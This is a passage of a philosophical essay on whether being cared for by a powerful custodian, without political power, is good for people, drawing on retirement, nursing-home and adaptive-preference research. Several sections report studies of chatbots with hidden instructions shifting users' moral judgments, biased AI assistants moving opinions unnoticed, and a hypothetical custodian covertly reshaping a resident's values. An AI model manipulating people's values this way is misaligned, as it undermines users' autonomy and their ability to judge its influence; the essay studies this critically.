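It is not clear how a value theorist should interpret this finding. Perhaps the unemployed Germans valued being respectable members of society, and retirement made them respectable. In that case, their satisfaction rose because their lives had improved, since they now fulfilled a value they had been failing to fulfil. Or perhaps they had valued doing useful work and stopped expecting it of themselves when they reached retirement age, so their lives were no better by their old standard. They would give the same answers to a questionnaire in both cases.

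Chan and colleagues expect the old attitudes to work to last for some time, especially if automation puts only some people out of work. If automation spreads gradually, people who lose their jobs early could therefore suffer more than those who lose them when everyone else does.

### Having a choice and getting what one wants

Retirement usually goes well. In large American surveys, over 90 per cent of retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people into retirement, about 70 per cent changed little, 25 per cent got worse and then recovered, and 5 per cent improved steadily. No group declined permanently, although the samples included only people who lived for about eight years after retiring.

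Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they were forced to retire, for example by a layoff, bad health or a relative who needed care. Their physical and mental wellbeing is worse than that of people who retired voluntarily, even when researchers adjust for health, income and type of job. Chan and colleagues conclude that agency and choice are a critical influence on how people fare without work.

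The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because voluntary retirees had a choice and also got what they wanted. Most people who are forced out wanted to stay, so they may be unhappy because they miss the job, because nobody asked them, or both. To separate these effects, researchers could study people who lost their jobs just as they were about to resign. If these people did as well as voluntary retirees, having the choice would seem to matter much less than liking the result.

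The study of mothers in the review supports this suspicion. Lucia Ciciolla and colleagues found that the match between a mother's employment and her wishes mattered most. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, behind even those who worked mainly because they needed the money and would rather have been at home. Value fulfilment theories can easily explain this finding, since they imply that the same arrangement may suit one woman and frustrate another. The finding is less helpful to the view that control is good for everybody. On this evidence, Ana would probably react to custody like a forced retiree, while a colleague who had longed to give up teaching might react like a voluntary one, even though the custodian had consulted neither of them.

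Many people want to keep working even after winning the lottery. In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 per cent of winners did. In one of the American studies, the average prize was $7.2 million, and those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or if their jobs were psychologically rewarding. The money let many of the Swedish winners take a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time and let others cut their hours, which gave them more control over their days.

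This is evidence of what people want, but it does not show that the winners who stayed had better lives than those who left. Some may have stayed out of the same attachment to their present lives that complicates the experience machine experiments. The winners' employers also still needed them, whereas Ana's pupils would learn more from the custodian, so no study of lottery winners can show how many people would keep working if others did better without their help.

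Retirees often find substitutes for work. Volunteering can improve older people's life satisfaction, sense of purpose and health. The benefits appear with as little as an hour a week and are greater when volunteers feel appreciated. This is encouraging for a custodian that wants to keep people happy, though it would have to leave them something to do that others would appreciate.

Retirement also does harm that people may not notice in their mood. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different retirement policies and found that retiring early significantly reduces cognitive ability. Later studies in the United States and Britain had similar results. Raibley would count this as a loss in itself if it made a person less able to pursue what she values. If custody had the same effect on Ana, she could be losing some of her ability to run her life while reporting that she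 was perfectly content.

### Depending on a provider who can change the terms

The Gulf states are the closest example of whole societies that are provided for. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. These jobs offered security, high pay and light workloads. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied than people who work for private companies. But both groups live under the same governments, so the comparison cannot show how their lack of political power affects either group.

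After oil prices collapsed in 2014, it became clearer that citizens who had done well out of the arrangement had little power to defend it. Chan and colleagues describe how governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, but many lacked the skills or would not accept the pay. When states also cut subsidies on necessities and people objected, the authorities often restricted civic life and increased repression.

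Dependent spouses face a similar risk. Liana Sayer and colleagues found that having a job makes it easier for a woman to leave an unhappy marriage but does not make women in satisfying marriages more likely to divorce. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, partly because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children.

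Most of the harm in these cases happens because the provider treats people badly or the provision ends, and hedonists can object to that as strongly as anyone. Bad treatment or lost support less easily explains why married men who depend entirely on their wives' income report more psychological discomfort than men who earn about half of the couple's income. But these men may feel uncomfortable because they think a husband ought to earn, not because their wives could stop supporting them.

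Surveys can show that dependence is often risky and that people worry about it. But they can hardly test whether domination in Sparrow's sense is bad for a person who never suffers from it or worries about it, because she would give the same answers as an independent person.

### Experiments in nursing homes

Living in a nursing home is closer to Ana's position than a marriage or a state job is, because the home supplies food, housing, medicine and company all at once. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that residents deteriorate partly because they live in a "virtually decision-free environment". They tested this in a Connecticut home, where an administrator told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves, offered them some choices and gave them plants to look after. The administrator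 told residents of another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants.

Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were more alert, took part in more activities and had a greater general sense of wellbeing. The changes in happiness were fairly small. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives scores for 45 people, about half of those in the experiment. The average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other floor. This difference was statistically significant.

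Much of the study's fame comes from a follow-up 18 months later, when nurses' ratings and measures of health still favoured the residents with more responsibility. Seven of these 47 residents had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group. But the published test of this difference contained an error, and Green (2014) reported that correcting it reduced the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.74. If the treatment had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twelve.

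The correction gives the figure as 1.73 and recommends "a more cautious interpretation". Hall quotes it in *Hotels and houseplants* and concludes that the treatment had no true effect on mortality. That conclusion is too strong, because the death rate was half as high in one group as in the other, and a sample of 91 people is too small to show whether this was luck. Hall's stronger criticism is that the researchers assigned treatments to floors and not to individuals. With only one floor per treatment, nobody can rule out that one floor had kinder nurses or fitter residents to begin with, which could explain the whole result.

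Even if the effect was real, the residents gained very little power. They could look after a plant and make some everyday decisions, but they could not change how the home was run, and the administrator could have withdrawn the new choices at any time. The experiment suggests that a custodian should leave people small decisions if it wants them to be cheerful and active, and a hedonist would welcome that advice. The experiment does not show whether the larger control that Ana lost would make a further difference to how people feel.

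Another experiment from the same year suggests that people in institutions may need predictability more than control. Richard Schulz randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups and sent students to visit three of them. One group decided when the students came and how long they stayed, a second knew the times in advance but could not change them, and a third received visits at random. Residents who could control or predict the visits did better than the rest on measures of health and mood. Control had no clear advantage over predictability, which a custodian could easily provide without giving up any power.

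Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later checked how the residents fared after the visits stopped. Those who had benefited declined sharply, while those who had received random visits or none stayed about the same. This is weak evidence, since each group had only around ten people, but it is a reason not to assume that a trial period of control is harmless. If Ana's custodian set up a residents' council for a year and then abolished it, the residents might end up unhappier than if the custodian had never consulted them.

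More recent research has larger samples but provides weaker evidence about causes. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) covers 30 reports on 2,668 people. Residents who felt more autonomous tended to have higher wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.33 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Residents who felt more controlled tended to have lower wellbeing, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.16. The first correlation is relatively large by the standards of psychology, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in wellbeing between residents.

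The relationship could also run the other way, since healthier and happier residents may find it easier to make their own decisions and persuade staff to let them. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials that could help settle this. In one, supporting residents' autonomy reduced their anxiety, and in the other it made them more physically active.

"Autonomy" in these studies also covers more than control, including feeling that staff listen, doing things because one enjoys or values them, and even feeling close to other people. Ana could have all of this under a considerate custodian and still have no power over the terms on which she lived. So the correlation of 0.33 is better evidence for treating dependent people with respect than for giving them power over those who look after them.

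*The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a paper on how institutions affect ageing, describes an American care facility that let residents decide when to get up and have breakfast. It also cites research in which adverse health events fell after care homes introduced a more homelike layout and routine. Since both changed together, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from residents having more say.

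### Acting on one's values and feeling well

Psychologists have also studied values more directly, and have usually found only weak and inconsistent relationships between how important particular values are to people and how well they feel. According to *Value fulfillment and well-being* (Hanel, 2023), wellbeing is more strongly related to whether people act in line with their values. Tiberius and Raibley would expect this, since caring about something is not enough to fulfil a value.

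The relationship might exist because acting on their values makes people feel better, or because people who already feel well find it easier to act on them. To find out which comes first, Hanel used a diary study in which 184 people provided 1,434 observations over nine days. Following the same people from day to day let Hanel test whether value fulfilment predicts later wellbeing, and vice versa.

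If acting on their values improves people's mood, a hedonist has a reason to want Ana to keep her class. If a good mood helps people act on their values, a custodian that keeps Ana cheerful may also be helping her to practise the cello and visit her daughter. But neither result would show that fulfilling a value is good for a person in itself, because such a study measures wellbeing by how people say they feel.

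Tiberius also requires more than acting in line with a value. Ana could truthfully write in a diary that she had acted on her concern for the town by writing to the custodian, even if it threw her letters away. Her diary would show the failure only if she learned what had happened to the letters, and nine days may be too short for her to find out.

Happiness may even change what people value. Ye, Bardi and Ng (2025), in *Happiness may Shape What We Value*, followed students in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom as they started university. They repeatedly measured the students' moods, life satisfaction and the importance they gave to values such as openness to change. If happiness does shape values, years of comfort could alter what Ana cares about even if the custodian never tried to influence her. If she then told a researcher that she was satisfied with her life, she might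 be judging it by standards she would not have had without the custodian.

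## Whether values fitted to a powerless life count

By the values Ana held when the custodian arrived, she is failing at two things she cares about, teaching and having a say in the town. Suppose that ten years later she no longer cares about either and has come to love gardening, which the custodian makes easy. On the simple formula, she scored 1.8 under custody with her old values. Without the two she was failing at, she scores 4.8. If gardening takes over their combined four points of importance and she realises it to a degree of 0.9, she scores 8.4. That is well above the 5.3 she scored before custody, although she has no more power than on the day the custodian took over.

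An adaptive value is one that a person forms or drops because of what is available to her. Such values lead to an argument that many people find hard to accept:

1. A person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils her own values.
2. People under custody may come to value only what custody allows.
3. They would then fulfil their values about as fully as anyone can.
4. So custody would then be good for them.

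The conclusion concerns only how well their lives go by the values they end up with. They might still have lost something in coming to hold those values, and a further problem is whether total value fulfilment can be compared between people with different values.

### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster made the problem famous in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no harm in keeping the grapes from him, because he does not want them. Elster objected that the fox thinks them sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach. The utilitarian's test would also be useless for choosing between policies if people's wants adapted completely to whatever they had, because every policy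 would then satisfy them.

Elster objected to only some of the changes of desire that make life easier. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately try to want less so that their desires fit the world, which Elster called character planning. The fox's opinion changes without his noticing, through a psychological drive that relieves the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have. Someone who plans her character usually learns to appreciate what she has, while the fox belittles what he lacks. Ana would sound like a Stoic if she said that she would still like a vote but had decided to give her energy to the garden, and more like the fox if she said that council meetings had always been a waste of time.

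Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has tried both gardening and politics and learned that she prefers gardening will usually still prefer it when politics becomes possible again. If she had merely adapted to being shut out of politics, she would tend to want it again once it was within reach. In principle, the custodian could therefore find out which process had changed Ana by offering her a real say and seeing whether she wanted it.

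Ana's beliefs, choices and desires can adapt while her values stay the same. She may decide that the council never achieved anything, stop writing to the custodian because it never answers, or lose any urge to go to meetings. But she has lost the value only when she no longer cares about having a say or treats it as a measure of how her life is going. A neighbour who has merely stopped complaining is still failing at something he values, so an observer who took his silence for contentment would overestimate his wellbeing.

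### The happy slave

Tiberius discusses a slave who is happy because he has come to value what slavery allows him. Many people would say that he only thinks his life is going well. Tiberius cannot simply agree, because on her theory any criticism of his values has to start from his own outlook. She concludes that his life might go well for him, but need not.

The words "need not" leave much room for criticism. A slave who loves his children has a reason to mind that his owner can sell them. If he takes pride in serving well but has to suppress his anger every day, that value does not suit his emotions. Nearly all enslaved people have had attachments that slavery threatened, so a friend could usually find grounds for criticism within the slave's own outlook. Enslaved people also had strong reasons to tell their owners that they were content, so it would be naive to take such statements at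 face value.

Ana's contentment is harder to criticise in this way because her custodian is much kinder than a slave owner. It does not take her daughter away or make her work when she is ill. A friend might still ask whether she can rely on the custodian, or whether she feels a pang when she walks past the school. If she is sure of the custodian and feels no pang, Tiberius's theory gives the friend little reason to say that her new values are wrong for her.

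Slavery would be a grave wrong even if every slave were content, but that does not show that it is bad for the contented slave himself. If nothing in his present outlook supports that judgment, people who hold it have to look at how he came to have his values.

### How hard is it to change someone's values?

Raibley thinks theories based on values have an advantage in offering no short cut to wellbeing. A person can satisfy more of her desires by learning to want what she already has or can easily get, and she can become more satisfied with her life by lowering her standards. She will find it harder to change what she really cares about. Ana, for example, cannot stop caring about the town merely because it would be convenient.

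This is a reason to doubt that people under custody would adapt quickly, but it mainly concerns people who try to change their own values. A custodian has decades in which to change people's values, and controls much of what they hear, whom they meet and which of their efforts succeed. Raibley allows that parents can implant values. In one version of Claudia's story, her parents taught her to prize wealth and status by criticising her and withholding affection when she acted on other values. They also gave her bad arguments that she is still ill-equipped to criticise. Parents can do this with much less control over society than a custodian would have.

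Implanted values may affect how people feel about their lives. Drawing on the psychologist E. Tory Higgins, Raibley says that people who live up to ideals imposed on them by others usually feel a kind of calm, but find their lives joyless and empty. A custodian that taught its residents to value obedience might therefore leave them placid, with little enthusiasm for anything, and well short of the model agent. It could avoid this result by teaching them to love gardening, music and each other's company, since most people enjoy such things.

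Recent experiments suggest that short conversations with a chatbot can change people's moral judgments. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight afterwards and to 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other four acts did not change significantly.

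There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so the ratings might have moved without it. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but comparing the two chatbots cannot rule it out, because ratings of the acts in the control group started much nearer the middle. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, on the grounds that participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but someone can like a chatbot and still know that it is trying to persuade her. Most importantly for Raibley's claim, a person could change her mind about the manager without caring any less about fairness.

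Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to complete a standard questionnaire about their values. Some participants first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Compared with the readers, those who talked with an AI gave more weight to personal values, especially ones like achievement and power, relative to social ones. This was a small to moderate shift of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and it had almost vanished by the next task, which everyone did without AI.

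Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active in a particular judgment from a person's broader ranking of values, which usually changes slowly over years. Their result fits Raibley's claim, since people's priorities soon returned to roughly where they had been. But they also cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. No such experiment has lasted ten years, and Ana's custodian would have at least that long. Values may well be hard to manipulate in an afternoon, but that is little assurance for people who spend most of their lives under one custodian.

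### Values that respond to evidence

The values of Raibley's model agent have to respond to evidence. This does not necessarily exclude values that people hold only because they are powerless, since dropping a hopeless value can itself be a response to evidence. The fox's mistake is to treat the height of the grapes as evidence of how they taste, when it is only good evidence that he will not get them. Similarly, Ana's powerlessness is a good reason to stop planning her week around the council, but she would make the fox's mistake if she inferred from it that having a say in her town was never worth the trouble.

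Raibley can use this distinction only up to a point. The fox could check how the grapes taste, but on Raibley's theory any fact about how much self-government is worth to Ana depends on what she cares about. The relevant evidence is what having a say involves and how she feels with and without it. After ten years she may truthfully report that she is happier without the meetings and never misses them. This is information about her own emotional nature, and it supports her new values. The test therefore does not exclude all adaptation, though it does exclude adaptation that rests on a mistake, such as believing that the council governed badly when its records show otherwise.

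*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* identifies another mistake, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind a preference. Suppose Ana used to want a vote because she thought adults should govern themselves. She no longer wants one. She says she still believes adults should govern themselves, and that she does so by deciding what to plant. Her reason seems the same, but "govern themselves" now means much less to her. If she noticed the change, she might find that her old reason still supported wanting a vote.

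A custodian could also control the evidence. If it hid the council's successes, Ana's new values might be a reasonable response to a misleading picture of the past. Raibley can say that these values are not adequately informed. But he is wary of requiring too much information, as in Lynn's case, so he would have to say how much a custodian can leave out before the values it has encouraged stop counting.

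### Autonomy and authenticity

L. W. Sumner holds that a person's life goes well when she is satisfied with it, provided that her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. This condition addresses contented victims of oppression, whose satisfaction is not autonomous if they judge their lives by standards that others have drilled into them. A value fulfilment theorist could similarly hold that fulfilling a value benefits a person only if the value is really her own.

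It is hard to say what makes a value a person's own. Sumner suggests that an upbringing leaves her autonomous if it does not damage her ability to examine her values critically, including the ones it taught her. Her approval of her values is not enough, because whatever changed them may also have changed what she approves of. Some influence must be allowed, since all children get their first values from other people. A girl whose parents taught her to love music can still ask whether she really wants to practise every day. If a custodian brought her up so that she could not seriously ask whether people should govern themselves, her contentment with its rule would not be autonomous.

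The philosopher Ben Colburn thinks that the problem with adaptive preferences is covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while she is unaware that it does. The fox cannot go on thinking that the grapes are sour while admitting that he thinks so only because they are out of reach, whereas a Stoic can know why she wants less and still want less. One could test Ana by showing her how the custodian had steered her towards gardening. If she lost interest in it, the influence had probably depended on her ignorance. If she still wanted to garden, it had not, or at least no longer did.

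In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose a similar condition for people who make decisions with the help of AI. They argue that a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her most central commitments. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The writers' opinions moved towards that side, but only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their views, and 30 per cent when it did not. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with the help of a biased AI system kept making more errors after the help stopped.

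Both experiments were short and concerned opinions and errors rather than values. Buijsman and colleagues think small, unnoticed shifts could add up to different values over years of use, which is plausible but goes well beyond this evidence. Their comparison between values and skills is more useful for understanding Ana. If she loses a skill by relying on the custodian, she may notice and recover it with practice, but if her values change, she will judge her old values by her new ones and may resist anyone who tries to restore them.

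Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", which means designing AI systems to slow people down at certain points so that they reflect on what they are doing. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well this works. Ana would need it early, because once her central commitments had changed, her love of a private life would fit them, and discovering the change might not trouble her.

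Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people already leave moral judgments to AI. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Because transcripts rarely reveal what users value, the researchers mainly measured a conversation's potential to distort users' value judgments. The potential counted as severe if, for example, a user said she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations reached this level. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for Claude's moral verdicts, often about people in their lives, and rarely argued with the answers.

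Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in this sample in which a user had clearly made an inauthentic value judgment. This is weak evidence that no user had made one, because they could detect such cases only if the user showed some recognition of the problem, such as regret, in the same conversation. A person whose values have quietly changed may have nothing to regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A custodian that relied on residents' approval to check whether it was influencing them too much could easily miss the problem.

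The study also shows that authenticity and power are different. Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions do not match them. They think even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of her situation. By this standard, Ana would not be disempowered, even with no power over the custodian, if she understood her position and acted on values of her own. So an authenticity condition alone cannot show that custody is bad for people.

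It is also unclear what follows when a value fails such a condition. If fulfilling it counts for nothing, a woman whom the custodian conditioned to love her garden gains nothing from growing it successfully, even over 20 happy years, which is hard to believe. Her old values cannot easily replace it, because she no longer holds them. One could say instead that fulfilling an inauthentic value benefits her less than fulfilling an authentic one. But if the reduction were small, she might still score higher than before. If gardening counted at half its usual weight, for example, Ana would score 6.6.

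### In defence of adaptive values

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences that other philosophers dismiss as irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner thinks that whether such a preference is rational depends on whether the person would endorse it on suitable reflection. Examples that support him are easy to find. A boy who grows up far from the sea takes up chess instead of sailing. A woman who cannot have children becomes devoted to her pupils. It would be absurd to say that the boy's victories at chess did him no good because he would have preferred sailing if he had lived on the coast.

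The philosopher Dale Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are really a problem, but he argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Suppose two women value only obeying their husbands, one because she had no alternative and the other because she chose it from many alternatives. If a life of obedience is bad for the first woman, it is hard to see why it should be good for the second. The first woman might be worse off because somebody lied to her, frightened her or taught her to think little of herself, but that would be a problem however many alternatives she had.

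On this view, Ana's love of gardening isn't flawed merely because she turned to it when she lost her say. A critic would need to find another fault, such as a false belief or hidden manipulation. This seems right about Ana's wellbeing, but adaptation still matters when people use her contentment as evidence. If residents say they are content whether their custodians are kind or harsh, no one can tell from their answers which kind they have.

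Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, accepts that adaptive preferences can be autonomous and can properly guide the person who holds them, but gives reasons for caution about their role in politics. Ana may be right to devote herself to her garden even if the custodian would be wrong to cite her contentment as a reason for keeping its power.

Trying to reverse an adaptation can also do harm. A deeply held value usually supports others, and Ana's garden may now be where she meets her friends and what she talks about with her daughter. If a well-meaning visitor talked her back into her old values while the custodian kept its power, her score would fall from 8.4 to 1.8. It is less risky to correct a false belief, or to give people more choices and let them respond as they like. The custodian, unlike the visitor, can give Ana more choice by offering her a say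 in the town.

### Four ways of coming to the same value

Suppose four residents are equally devoted to a private life and equally happy to leave the town to the custodian. Ana reached this outlook by reflection. She compared what the council had achieved with what she had given up for it and, knowing that the custodian would not give way, decided to care about other things. Her neighbour drifted into it, feeling the loss of the meetings a little less each year. Mira, who is 20, has only known life under the custodian. Leo used to be the keenest member of the council. The custodian deliberately changed what he cared about by choosing the news he saw, introducing him to contented people and praising him whenever he stayed at home.

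If their lives are otherwise alike, all four fare equally well under hedonism and the simple value formula. Tiberius would ask whether each person's value suits their emotions, fits with their other values and survives reflection, and Bruckner would also ask about reflection. All four might pass. Leo is more likely than Ana to have some buried conflict, but if he has none, how he came by his value makes no further difference. Other tests can separate the four because their results depend on where a value came from or how it would respond to new information.

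| Test | Ana reflected | Her neighbour drifted | Mira grew up with it | The custodian shaped Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raibley: does the value respond to evidence? | Yes | Yes, if he found that he was happier without meetings | Only if she could learn about other ways of life | Probably not, if the custodian hid evidence |
| Sumner: can the person examine the value critically? | Yes | Probably | Depends on her education | Doubtful |
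| Colburn: could the person know its cause and keep it? | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Buijsman and colleagues: could the person notice the change? | Yes | Yes, if he looked back | She had no earlier value to change | Only if he could discover what the custodian did |

The neighbour's case is the most ordinary. People get over lost jobs and failed marriages in much the same way, usually without deciding to. If drifting alone disqualified a value, much of what older people care about would not count. It seems better to discount his value only if there is some further fault, such as an increasingly inaccurate memory of the council.

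Leo's case looks clear, but a more careful custodian could make it much less so. It could tell him what it was doing and show him only true reports of long, quarrelsome meetings. He would then know why he had changed and have some evidence for his new value, and he might well keep it. Parents and teachers also choose what to show children, but a pupil can usually go to a library or ask somebody else, while everything Leo learns about politics comes through the custodian. Even people who don't want to run the town therefore have a reason to want sources of information that the custodian does not control. Without them, they would find it very hard to tell whether their values had passed any of these tests.

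Mira is the hardest to assess. She has not given up a value, so she has no earlier values to compare with her present ones. If her school taught her fairly about self-government and she does not care about it, there is little reason to discount her values. If the school left it out, Sumner might deny that her contentment was autonomous, but nobody could say with much confidence what she would otherwise have cared about. Ana, her neighbour and Leo all remember the council, but if custody lasted for a few generations, everyone living under it would have grown up as Mira did.

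## Whether something is lost when values change

Suppose Ana's new values count in full. She came to them by reflection, she knows what the custodian has done, and she would keep them even if it offered her a real say in the town. Her life could go well by these values and still be worse than it was, or worse than it might have been. To find out, we have to compare lives in which she holds different values, and philosophers disagree about which values to judge them by.

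### Judging a life by the values held in it

Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, proposes that a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of then match the conditions she values then. Valuing is broader here than in Tiberius's theory, and includes wanting something, enjoying it or believing it is good. The proposal extends the alienation objection to a person's own past. Ana may no longer care about the things she once wanted, so her past desires do not determine what is good for her now.

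People can be aware only of what is true, so Ana cannot be aware of teaching children who only pretend to learn, and sham lessons would do nothing for her wish to teach. But Shogenji would accept belief in place of awareness, as long as the theory came with a warning against self-deception, because false beliefs tend to lead people into bad plans. A custodian that kept up the pretence for the rest of Ana's life would remove most of that danger. If belief is enough, sham pupils might then do her as much good as real ones.

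To compare lives with different values, Shogenji writes W(x | y) for the wellbeing of life x as judged by the values a person would have in life y. In the main example, someone can become a modestly successful musician or live in idle comfort, and currently finds both equally attractive. As a musician she would mix with like-minded people and come to value that life more, while in idle comfort she would get bored and come to value it less. But she might still prefer idleness to music when bored, because by then she would hate the thought of practising every day. In that case W(musician | idle) would be lower than W(idle | idle).

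Shogenji calls W(musician | idle) observed wellbeing, because the idler is looking at the musician's life from outside, with values that do not belong to it. She should instead compare W(musician | musician) with W(idle | idle), by imagining how each life would seem to her if she had the values that go with it. By this measure, called simulated wellbeing, the musician's life is better, even if the idler would never agree to swap.

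Two definitions follow, for a set of available lives C₁ to Cₙ:

*She regrets choosing Cᵢ if and only if W(Cᵢ | Cᵢ) < W(Cⱼ | Cⱼ) for some Cⱼ.*

*Her choice of Cᵢ is ratified if and only if W(Cᵢ | Cᵢ) < W(Cⱼ | Cⱼ) for no Cⱼ.*

In this sense of the word, the bored idler regrets her choice by definition, even if she never feels regret or wishes she had practised the violin.

More than one choice can be ratified. Two lives might be exactly equal, but Shogenji thinks that more often nobody can rank them. A musician may see that she would also have been satisfied as a philosopher, but be unable to say which life would have been better, because they are good in different ways and by different values. She can then choose either without regret.

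The theory also includes advice about what to value, which subjectivists have usually found hard to give. A person's values are defective if fulfilling them would lead to regret, and she then has reason to change them. People cannot change their values at will, but she can choose surroundings and company that are likely to change hers.

### Dropping values and adding new ones

In the first case, Ana stops caring about teaching and the town, as some unemployed people may stop caring about work when they reach retirement age, and takes up nothing in their place. Her life in custody then scores 4.8, compared with 5.3 for her old life. But the highest possible score has fallen from 10 to 6, so her score as a proportion of it has risen from 0.53 to 0.8. She is therefore worse off if wellbeing adds up the fulfilment of her values and better off if it averages them.

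If the total is what matters, Ana regrets custody in the defined sense, but she would not feel any regret, because her old life scores only 3.5 by her remaining values. If a custodian asked her whether she would like to go back, she would truthfully say no.

Shogenji gives no formula, but the phrase "to the extent" fits a proportion better than a total. But if wellbeing is a proportion, a man who cares only about his morning coffee, and always gets it, would have a perfect score. A custodian could then improve nearly anyone's life by getting her to stop caring about whatever she was doing worst at, until she cared about only one or two easy things.

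Totals have the opposite problem, because they rise when someone gains values that are easy to fulfil. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. In Derek Parfit's less extreme example, someone injects a person with an addictive drug. She wakes every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and she always has plenty of the drug. If wellbeing is the total of satisfied desires, her life has improved.

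The machine is less of a problem for value fulfilment theories than for simple desire theories, because it is hard to see how anyone could build a life around the number of fish in a river. Raibley's own-activity condition would also exclude the fish. But neither defence excludes gardening or chess, which people do value and have to do for themselves.

Zinke accepts that changing people's preferences is sometimes right. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents are right to interest her in painting instead. A natural rule is to satisfy people's existing preferences where possible, and to change them only where it is not. By that rule the custodian should give Ana a say, since it could easily do so. But Zinke points out that nothing in the idea of satisfying preferences supports the rule, and that its appeal seems to come from autonomy or from being the author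 of one's own preferences. Anyone who cares only about Ana's total has the same difficulty explaining why the custodian should have started with the values she had.

Now suppose that Ana takes up gardening and chess, gives each an importance of 2 and realises each to a degree of 0.8. Her total under custody is then 8.0. Her values again have a combined importance of 10, so she does better under custody by her new values than she used to do by her old ones, whether we compare totals or proportions. The four possible judgments are as follows.

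| | By the values she held before custody | By the values she holds after ten years of it |
|---|---|---|
| Her old life | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Her life under custody | 1.8 | 8.0 |

The 3.5 depends on scoring gardening and chess at zero in her old life, because she did neither. The 1.8 depends on treating custody as just as bad for her old wish to teach as it was at the start. All these totals count health that others supply. If it did not count, both custody scores would be a point lower, but none of the comparisons would change.

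By Ana's old values, custody is 3.5 points worse than her old life, and by her new values it is 4.5 points better. Shogenji would compare W(old life | old life) = 5.3 with W(custody | custody) = 8.0. If these numbers are comparable, keeping her old life would have led to regret, so the values that made her want to keep it were defective. When Ana was 45, the right advice for her later wellbeing would have been to accept custody and let it change her.

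Many people will find this conclusion hard to accept, but that is not an objection by Shogenji's standards. Shogenji judges a theory by whether it gives people reason to pursue their wellbeing and shows them how to achieve it. Shogenji does not use intuitions about imaginary cases to decide between theories, partly because ideas of a good life differ so much between cultures.

But the numbers may not be comparable. Ana does better under custody on all three of the values she keeps, so that part of the comparison is clear. The rest sets 1.8 points from teaching and the town against 3.2 from gardening and chess, and it is doubtful whether a point of one is worth a point of the other. If it isn't, it may be that neither life is better. Shogenji gives an example. Someone who cannot choose between earning $110 and a day at the beach may still be unable to choose when the offer rises to $120, even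 though $120 is better than $110. Similarly, a stronger chess club would improve Ana's life under custody without settling whether it was better than her old one. Both lives would be ratified, and she could not use the theory to choose between them.

### Whose values decide?

Bykvist (2007) defends much the same comparison in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. In one example, a philosopher must choose between teaching in Oxford and playing folk fiddle in Sweden, and knows that he will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In another, a woman deciding whether to marry knows that she will come to prefer the option she rejects. Bykvist argues that in both cases one should compare how much the person would favour each life while living it. On his view, how someone would feel about a life they had not led is irrelevant to how good that life would be for them.

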